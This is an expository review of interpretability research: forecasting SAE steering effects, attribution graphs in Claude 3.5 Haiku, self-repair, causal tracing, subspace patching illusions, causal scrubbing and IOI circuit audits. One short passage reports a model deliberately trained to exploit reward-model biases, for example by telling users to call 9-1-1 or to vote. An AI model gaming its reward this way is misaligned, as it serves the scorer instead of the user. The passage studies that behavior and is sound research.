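The combined forecast beat one based only on how often a feature is active, by an average rank correlation of 0.19 in Gemma 2 to 0.45 in Llama 3.1. Correlations of this size help in choosing among many features but leave a lot of uncertainty about any one of them.

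The best single statistic differed between models, and sometimes between outcomes within one model. In Pythia, the direct effect on logits best predicted collateral spread, but crowding best predicted stability. Someone who learned to avoid crowded features in GPT-2 therefore can't assume that the same rule works best in other models.

Duan then used the forecasts to choose features. Duan fitted the regression on some features, ranked the others by forecast, and steered on new text with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking. For this test, Duan measured stability without regard to whether an effect was reversed, and measured collateral spread relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

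| Model | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Screening helped on both measures only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there is not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, stability was low in both groups, and even features the regression rated as clean changed the logits in quite different directions from one context to another.

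Crowding is also related to how hard a feature is to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need less steering strength to produce a fixed change in how often a model refuses requests. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and no stronger than −0.266 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen3 8B it was about zero among the features that produced the fixed change at all. In the smaller Gemma 2 it weakened and was no longer statistically significant in the deepest layer tested. Where the correlation held, crowding helped rank features by the strength they needed, but a regression explained almost none of the variation in the strength itself.

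A plausible reason is that steering along one direction also moves the activation along its neighbors, in proportion to how similar they are. Neighbors with a related role add to the intended effect, while those with other roles should add side effects. Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 did have more collateral spread. The features that are easiest to steer may therefore also have some of the largest side effects, but Khan and colleagues did not measure these.

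### Discovery scores against measured effects

Researchers often find candidate features by checking which ones vary with a behavior across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether such scores forecast the effect of steering. One common score is the coefficient of a linear probe:

β = cov(s, Y) / var(s)

Here s is how far the activation at the last token extends along the feature's direction, and Y is the log-probability of the right answer. β may not equal the change in Y that one unit of steering would cause.

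A probe can wrongly predict that steering a feature will change the answer. Suppose that two features always have the same activation and that only the second one affects the answer. The probe gives the first feature a coefficient of 1 because its activation rises and falls with the answer, but steering the first feature alone doesn't change the answer. Ordinary prompts can't reveal this, because the two activations never differ on them. Guo and colleagues proved more generally that if steering moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, then without further assumptions about the network, no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs can determine even the sign of the effect.

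Access to the network's internals supplies the missing information. *Attribution* uses the gradient g, which lists how fast the answer's log-probability would change with each number in the activation:

attribution = average over prompts of d · g

One backward pass through the model gives g for each prompt.

The researchers compared both scores with the measured effects of steering in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1. The tasks included naming a country's capital and adding numbers. For each task they chose the ten features with the largest probe coefficients, giving 380 feature-task pairs, and then recalculated the coefficients on other prompts. In the typical pair, the coefficient was about 130 times as large as the steering effect in GPT-2 and about 400 times as large in the bigger Gemma 2 model. The coefficient had the wrong sign in 21 to 50% of pairs, depending on the model.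 Attribution had the right sign in all 380 pairs and almost exactly matched the size of the steering effect.

The size of the gap is well supported, because noise in the coefficients was far too small to produce it in a simulation. The wrong signs are weaker evidence, since noise alone could have made about half of the signs disagree. Still, 22 of the 80 pairs where both scores clearly differed from zero had opposite signs.

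Attribution's near-perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears, because these steering steps changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent, and a gradient is accurate almost by definition for such tiny steps. Larger steps are a better test. When the researchers added as much of a feature as its highest observed activation, attribution still predicted the right sign in 93 to 98% of pairs. At five times that amount, its prediction was off by more than half the predicted size in 39 to 74% of pairs. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used an even larger step, so a gradient computed on the unsteered model may predict that kind of steering poorly.

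Removing features gives an independent check. Gemma 2 assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient correctly predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, but more broadly, where removing a feature had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe scored this low partly because it reads only the last token. If a feature is active only earlier in the text, the probe predicts no change, which counts as an error.

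### The same feature in different contexts

Guo and colleagues averaged effects over similar prompts, but forecasting a feature's steering effect in general also requires the feature to have much the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues, who removed the same feature from Gemma 2 in many contexts, expected this consistency to depend on the feature's role. A *value-like* feature represents a fixed piece of information, such as a connection to Paris, so it might be expected to have a similar effect wherever it appears. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation, such as copying a word from the prompt, so its effect should change with the word.

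Researchers found 239 pointer-like features by looking for ones that were active in nearly all prompts of a task, whatever the answer. In one task, where the model had to learn from the prompt which words go with which label, removing nine of these features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet only 3 of the 239 changed the logits in one consistent direction. For 74, the changes were scattered over many directions, and 159 fit none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

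This is what one would expect of features that copy. The results for value-like features are more surprising. Hoang and colleagues studied features that help determine which country the model associates with a city. Of the 10,632 with enough data to analyze, only 25 had an effect with one consistent direction. Between 14 and 36% had effects confined to a few directions, depending on the type of SAE. Their effects were therefore more orderly than those of pointer-like features, but still lacked the single direction that people usually assume when steering. These results cover one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

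### Understanding and statistical regularity

One test of whether a forecast rests on understanding is whether it would still work for a feature that nobody had interpreted. Attribution would, because it depends on the network's own computation and doesn't require knowing what the feature represents. For the same reason, it can't indicate what a steered model will write about. Duan's statistics, including crowding, don't require an interpretation either, and they depend on regularities that have to be measured again in each setting. When Duan kept Llama 3.1 the same but used an SAE dictionary four times as large, the forecasts still beat the simple baselines. However, screening then improved stability instead of collateral spread, so what it improves evidently depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

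Forecasts of content do rest on an interpretation, though often a shallow one. To predict that the business feature will produce talk of war, a person has to read its list of promoted words and see what they have in common, but doesn't need to know how the later layers work. The output score mostly automates this by measuring, in a single run, whether the listed words become more likely.

The clearest attempt to forecast a steering effect from a feature's role is the distinction between values and pointers, and it was right only about pointers. It correctly suggests that a pointer, such as a feature that helps with copying, won't promote a fixed set of words. It also suggests that a value, such as a feature that represents a fact about a city, will have a consistent effect, but Hoang and colleagues almost never found one.

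## Interventions on circuits and located components

A prediction about steering usually concerns one feature. A circuit links several components in a chain, so it also implies which other parts of the network should change when someone alters one component, and which should not.

### Tracing the capital of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced such chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a method from its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, an SAE-like network that imitates the model's MLPs with 30 million features. For a single prompt, they then computed an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are features and whose connections record how much each feature raises or lowers another's activity. The graph describes the imitation, so it only supplies hypotheses about Claude. The researchers tested these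 by changing the features' activity in the original model. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

The simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "say Austin". If the model relied mostly on this shortcut, as it might if it had memorized a similar sentence, changing the "Texas" features should have little effect on its answer.

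| Change to the model | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" does not | As predicted; the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" does not | As predicted |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The answer becomes Sacramento | Sacramento |

The replacement is the best of these tests, because disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the one correct answer for California. The researchers took the California features from the same question asked about Oakland. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger injection.

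An arithmetic case gave an equally exact prediction. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year 1995. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model adds the volume number to the year before the journal's founding (36 + 1959). If so, replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 should make the year end in 8. After the swap, the model predicted 1998.

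Another test used a model that developers had deliberately trained to give answers that fit known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Across 50 samples, after a list of law schools, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Inhibiting the features for these biases reduced the rates to 6% and 0%, respectively.

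Some of the agreement between graph and model is automatic. The method holds features before a chosen layer at their altered values, so the effects on those features can't contradict the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output, which the method doesn't guarantee.

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Someone forecasting behavior on a randomly chosen prompt would usually have no useful graph to work from. The researchers also say they did not formally preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

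Attribution graphs may also be better at identifying important connections than at predicting the size of their effects. *DifFRACT* (2026) tested this in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] by removing single features from the original model. Effects tended to grow with the graph's predicted influence, but connections with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effect.

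### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

This suggested that the model picks candidate words at the line break and then writes toward one of them. If so, suppressing "rabbit" there should change the words that lead up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. It did, and the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". In a related test, the researchers suppressed both words and injected "green" at different positions. The intervention affected the last word only at the line break.

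The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The timing of the injection mattered, and the rest of the line changed to fit the new word. These two results are more distinctive than the 70% figure, since steering toward a word might be expected to produce it anyway. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

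Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behavior in five openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required a planned word's representation to cause the model both to write that word later and to write earlier words that fit it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a plan to write "accountant" should make the model choose "an" over "a".

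The largest of the five models chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases a model had gotten right. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had gotten wrong, even in some of the models that usually got it wrong. Doing the same to random features did not help. Changing the planned-word features had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the usual choice and needs no plan.

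The prediction held up less well for rhyming couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme in advance, but they seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. The finding from Claude therefore did not generalize to these models, at least for couplets.

### A maze network with recorded forecasts

A project on a much smaller network left a public record of forecasts. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that controls a mouse in a maze. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

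About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers found 11 channels whose high values seemed to track the cheese's location. If these channels carry only that location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should change the network's move only if the cheese is somewhere else in that maze. They tested this in 200 mazes, at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. Replacing the activations had more effect when the locations differed, as predicted, but the 11% means that the channels also carry something else.

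The researchers then tried to redirect the mouse by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations at the position of a chosen target. They scored the result by the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to the target:

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. With a probability of 0.647 per move, the mouse would follow a ten-move path without error only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

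Alex Turner, who supervised the project, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* shortly before the results appeared in March 2023. In it he asked readers for probabilities on a list of questions, including whether the network would store some influence on its decisions in an obviously interpretable way, so that changing an activation would change where the mouse went. Readers who gave a single figure put this at 50 to 90%, and the edit to one activation showed that it was true.

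Readers were less accurate about how far such control would extend. One was 75% confident that the team would find no easy edit that brought the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When the reader later asked, a team member guessed that edits to about 11 activations worked 50% of the time for the top-left and 14% for the bottom-right. By that guess, the forecast was wrong about the top-left corner and right about the bottom-right. Readers also forecast whether easy edits could send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes. Their answers varied widely, and the team did not report the success rate needed to settle the question.

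The team had also recorded predictions of its own, and the forum post that first reported the results, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes several:

- They expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter even after accounting for walking distance. It did in the main data, but in a second batch of mazes some analyses found no such effect.
- They expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the fork was close to the corner. The regression gave the opposite sign, which they later judged to be a statistical artifact.
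- In January 2023, Turner gave a 60% chance that simple arithmetic on activations could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. Later steering results broadly support this, but "modify values" is too vague to score exactly.

The first two predictions came from a theory about how training shapes goals, not from the network's internals. A regression on three distances in the maze, which also ignored the internals, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would gave 71.4% accuracy.

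The project's best-known result, redirecting the mouse by changing one activation, has no recorded forecast because Turner tried it on a hunch before writing down a prediction. The *cheese vector* is a better example of a mechanism leading to a prediction. It is the difference between a layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracting it made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Peli Grietzer suggested that this worked by hiding the cheese at one location. If so, the same vector should work in other mazes with cheese in the same place, and it did.

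### When later layers compensate

When someone removes name-mover heads from GPT-2, other heads take over, which is an example of *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair across whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how much the logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose information they might need. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller:

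total effect = direct effect − compensation by later layers

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit, and later layers restore 1.4 when it is ablated. The logit then falls by only 0.6, so the layer seems less than a third as important as it was in the normal run. These numbers are invented, but they match the typical result for the middle layers, where compensation restored about 70% of the loss. The compensation came from a later attention layer, which contributed more to the answer, and from late MLPs, which normally push the preferred answer down but pushed it down less after the ablation.

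This result also refuted an earlier prediction. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If so, a model trained without dropout shouldn't compensate, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and examined the tokens where each head mattered most. They found that self-repair was noisy, which makes it hard to correct for in a particular case. They also found that some of it comes from *layer normalization*, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits:

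logit = (sum of the components' contributions) / σ

Here σ measures the size of the stream. In an invented example, two components contribute 6 and 2, and σ is 2, so the logit is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. Removing the second component would lower the logit to 6/2 = 3 if σ stayed the same. If σ also falls to 1.8, the logit is 6/1.8 ≈ 3.33, so the change in σ offsets a third of the expected loss even though the first component still contributes 6.

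A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. The direct effect is a better guide to what the component added in the normal run, though it leaves out anything the component did through later layers. But predicting what an ablation will do also requires predicting the compensation, which may be feasible on average. At layer 23 of 32 in the Chinchilla model, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

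### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Causal tracing* tries to locate the part of a model that recalls a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Kevin Meng, David Bau and their colleagues introduced it in 2022:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes unlikely.
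3. Repeat the noisy run with one recorded activation restored, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

tracing effect = P(Paris, noise with one activation restored) − P(Paris, noise)

Causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers as the place where the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one of these MLPs so that the model gave a new answer, and the success of these edits seemed to confirm the location. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, the layer with the largest tracing effect should also be the best one to edit.

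In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit a fact. They edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. Tracing was essentially no help in choosing the best layer for replacing one fact with another, and edits elsewhere could work better than edits at the location it indicated. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. The tracing effect was related to success in one of these, but the choice of layer predicted success much better.

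Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at the layer indicated by tracing doesn't show that success increases with the tracing effect, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other layer would be better. Supporting any of these claims requires a comparison with edits at other layers, which the earlier edits lacked.

Tracing could still correctly identify where information passes in a normal run. Layers add to a shared residual stream, so an edited layer can add a new answer even if another layer supplied the old one. Tracing tests whether restoring an activation is enough to bring back the old answer, while editing tests whether changed weights can override it, so the best place for one may not be the best for the other.

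### Waking a dormant pathway

Some interventions replace only part of an activation. In *subspace patching*, researchers change the component along a chosen direction v, which has length 1, and leave the rest alone:

new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) · v

Here h comes from the run that researchers are changing, and h′ comes from another run. If the output changes as expected, this suggests that the network uses v to carry the relevant information.

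Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated with a network of three hidden units that this conclusion can be wrong. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it on. The output can be written as 2h₂ + h₃, and the table shows what happens with inputs of 1 and 5:

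| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₁ and h₂ taken from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, patched toward input 5 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only the third unit carries the input to the output, but the patch along v changes the output from 1 to 5, as if the first two units did. This happens because the first unit differs between the runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is otherwise inactive. Ablating the direction v would be just as misleading. With an input of 1, it would leave activations of (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, although setting the first two units to zero leaves the output at 1.

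Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8% (figures as recounted in *Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). If the layer normally carried the information, patching all of it should also have had a large effect.

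They propose removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching again. In the small network this leaves only h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect survives in a real model, that is evidence against the illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The patch's effect is real, and we can predict that repeating the patch will give the same result. But no input ever activates h₂ in the small network, so the patch is useless for predicting how the unaltered network will respond to a new input.

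*Whose Effect Is It?* adds that an edit can activate a dormant pathway without being unusually large, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two runs. In the small network, the patch is about 2.8 long, while the first two units differ by 4. Checking for abnormally large edits would therefore miss the problem. The paper instead compares a patch's effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than the full replacement. The comparison isn't decisive on its own, because a full replacement also transfers other information, which could cancel a genuine effect.

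## Audits of published circuits and neuron explanations

Patching or ablating one component tests one claim about a network. Some researchers have audited whole published explanations to see how much of a network's behavior they account for. An explanation can fail an audit because it is false even for the inputs it was based on, or because it holds for those inputs but not for others. In the second case, it can still support predictions, as long as researchers know which inputs it covers.

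### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) starts from the idea that any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. Suppose a network reads three numbers and judges whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher thinks component A checks the first number, B checks the second, C doesn't matter, and D combines the results from A and B. If this is right, the researcher can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number above 3. The same swap isn't allowed for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

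Causal scrubbing makes the permitted swaps throughout the network at once:

1. For each component that matters, pick a random input that agrees with the original on whatever the component is supposed to compute.
2. Work backward from the output, and do the same for everything that feeds into that component.
3. Give the components that supposedly don't matter their activations on an unrelated input.
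4. Measure how much of the network's performance survives:

share recovered = (loss with random activations − loss after swaps) / (loss with random activations − normal loss)

A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm on average.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer, attention-only model, on text where induction is likely to help. Giving the induction heads' outputs from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so an explanation has 0.053 to recover. The researchers tested the standard account of induction in three parts and then as a whole:

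| Claim about the induction heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| What they copy depends only on the token at that position | 90% |
| Their keys depend only on the previous-token head | 79% |
| Their queries depend only on the current token | 51% |
| All three claims together | 35% |

Researchers from the 2022 study of induction heads had guessed the combined result roughly correctly when the team described the experiment to them, so they evidently knew that the standard account was a simplification.

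The team then refined the explanation to allow for the average effect of other first-layer heads, which also pass on some information about the current and previous tokens. This raised the score to 62%. Letting the last three tokens influence the match raised it to 76%, which may be because induction heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. Three first-layer heads also attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving these and the previous-token head unaltered raised the score to 91% but left more of their behavior unexplained. The final version treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, and it recovered 86%. The team chose each refinement after seeing where the last one fell short, so the 86% measures how well a fitted explanation performs and does not test an advance prediction.

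The other test case was a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced with 99.99% accuracy. The first explanation was that two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks the nesting. It recovered 88%. The score rose to 93% when Redwood Research added that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. This omission was not clear from the 88% alone. When the researchers specified in more detail how the heads compute these checks, the score fell to 72%.

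The 72% figure is hard to judge. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while a classifier that ignored the string and always gave the overall odds of balance (26%) would have a loss of 0.57. The altered network's loss is so high partly because the network is very confident when it is wrong. Its accuracy is still higher than that classifier's, at 82% to 74%. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret such percentages. The researcher proposed judging explanations by how useful they are for other tasks, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

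Variengien, who had helped find the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, also applied causal scrubbing to it. Buck Shlegeris, another member of both teams, later called the results mediocre and said that the negative findings from causal scrubbing had led Redwood to give up interpretability research.

### Circuits that miss the model's errors

A single score can also hide which predictions fail. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored circuits separately on the prompts that a model gets right and the prompts that it gets wrong:

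- *Correct agreement* is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives.
- *Error agreement* is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

The audit began with indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to choose between two names. It covered the original 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automated search methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning). All three methods look for circuits that reproduce the model's full output, including its errors, so their design doesn't favor correct answers. To run each circuit alone, the audit used mean ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages.

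| IOI circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original, found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 out of 1 by the usual measure, which compares average logit differences. Yet the circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong.

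The usual measures miss this because GPT-2 got only 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. A rule that always gives the right name would match the model on 99.1% of prompts without any knowledge of the network. Weighting the figures in the table by how often the model is right gives the four circuits an overall match of 96.5 to 98.8%. All four are therefore slightly worse than that rule at predicting GPT-2's choice on a random prompt.

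These errors occur on ordinary IOI prompts, which the circuits were meant to explain. The circuits may be sound explanations of how the model gets the right name, but they don't include everything that determines its choice on these prompts.

### Close calls and other settings

Errors might be hard for a circuit to reproduce because the model tends to make them by small margins. If the model prefers the wrong name by only 0.1 logits, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The original IOI circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers, but on only 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the pairing reduced the gap from 57 to 40 percentage points. A gap remained in all the IOI comparisons, so small margins explain only part of it.

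Differences in margin explain more of the gap between a circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers and its agreement with the model's errors when the model is larger. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%. For Gemma 2 on the easier version of the test, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes after margins were matched.

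The gap also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Switching from averages to activations from another prompt raised error agreement for the original IOI circuit to 40.6% but lowered correct agreement to 91.2%. Another published circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The same switch cut its gap from 41 points to 8, mostly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. An EAP-IG circuit for the same task had higher error agreement (69.4%) than correct agreement (65.6%), which shows that low error agreement isn't inevitable.

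A shortage of errors in the data used to find the circuits does not fully explain the low scores either. Gemma 2 got 38% of those ARC-Challenge questions wrong, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. For IOI, giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement with the model's errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement with its correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

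### Restoring the missing heads

If the IOI circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because it leaves out the parts that cause them, adding those parts should make it reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the original circuit, each one an attention head at one position in the prompt. They used the model's known errors to guide the search, chose 63 additions, and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts.

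| Circuit on held-out prompts | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| With 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |
| Original, with a constant push toward the wrong name | 98.93% | 20.4% |

In the control (last row), random additions of the same structure reached 17 to 41%, so making the circuit more error-prone in general doesn't reproduce the right errors. The chosen additions therefore capture something specific about when GPT-2 fails, and the result is a real prediction because they were chosen without using the test prompts.

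The gain is smaller in absolute terms because errors are rare. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of GPT-2's errors but lost 106 correct answers, so it still matched GPT-2 on fewer prompts overall than the rule that always gives the right name. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, exceeding the researchers' limit of 0.5.

They also traced how the restored heads cause errors. The IOI circuit relies on S-inhibition heads to steer the model away from the repeated name. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given, which changes how the S-inhibition heads work. In one prompt, someone "gave a bone to" someone else. When the researchers replaced the object information with that from a version that said "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held the S-inhibition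 heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

The three-step account of IOI concerns only names, so it doesn't imply that the object should matter. The finding also suggests a test on the unaltered model, since changing the object in the text should correct many of the same errors. The researchers made the substitution inside the circuit and left the prompt unchanged, so their result isn't direct evidence of how GPT-2 would respond to the new text.

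### Changed prompts

Zhang and colleagues used standard IOI prompts. Nainani and colleagues, who repeated the correct name ("Mary") in the prompts, also ran the original circuit by itself on them. The table gives the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John":

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
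| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The change that impairs the model hardly affects the circuit. With three mentions of "Mary", the circuit's preference for that name is more than twice as strong as the model's.

The cause is how researchers run a circuit alone. The original study had found that only the second "John" needed to feed into the heads that detect repeated names, so the test replaces their input at all other positions with averages. This leaves "John" as the only name these heads can detect as repeated. In the full model, they also receive input from the second "Mary", and the S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two names. When the circuit runs alone, that head attends mostly to "John", so the circuit gets the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 hacking*, after the label for the second mention of the subject. It can't show up on standard prompts,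 where only one name is repeated.

The three-step account of IOI therefore holds only for prompts that repeat just one name. The list of 26 heads also holds for the changed prompts. The circuits found on those prompts shared 92% of their connections with the original when "Mary" appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. A researcher could use the list to predict which heads will matter on a new prompt of this kind, but would need the full model to predict its confidence.

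### Running the search again

If an explanation names particular connections, a second search on similar data should also find them, but often it doesn't. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. The researchers used words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and ran the ACDC search three times for each, with a new sample of words each time.

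In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of word, but the circuits performed equally well. A circuit's accuracy on data from another run was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own data.

Circuits for rare and common words also differed slightly more from each other than circuits from repeated runs did, which could suggest that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism. If so, the connections found only for rare words should mainly help with rare words. Makou and colleagues tested this by adding connections specific to one frequency range to a core shared by all the circuits. On average, these connections helped with words from other ranges 81 to 97% as much as with words from their own range, depending on the model. In every model above 70 million parameters, adding the connections shared by at least three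 of the five word sets recovered at least 99% of what the core lacked.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable routes through the same mechanism. Their tests can detect real differences. When they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, the same tests found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The negative result has limits. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits also agreed on whether an individual example would be answered correctly in only 78 to 93% of cases, so circuits with the same average accuracy can give different forecasts for a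 particular prompt.

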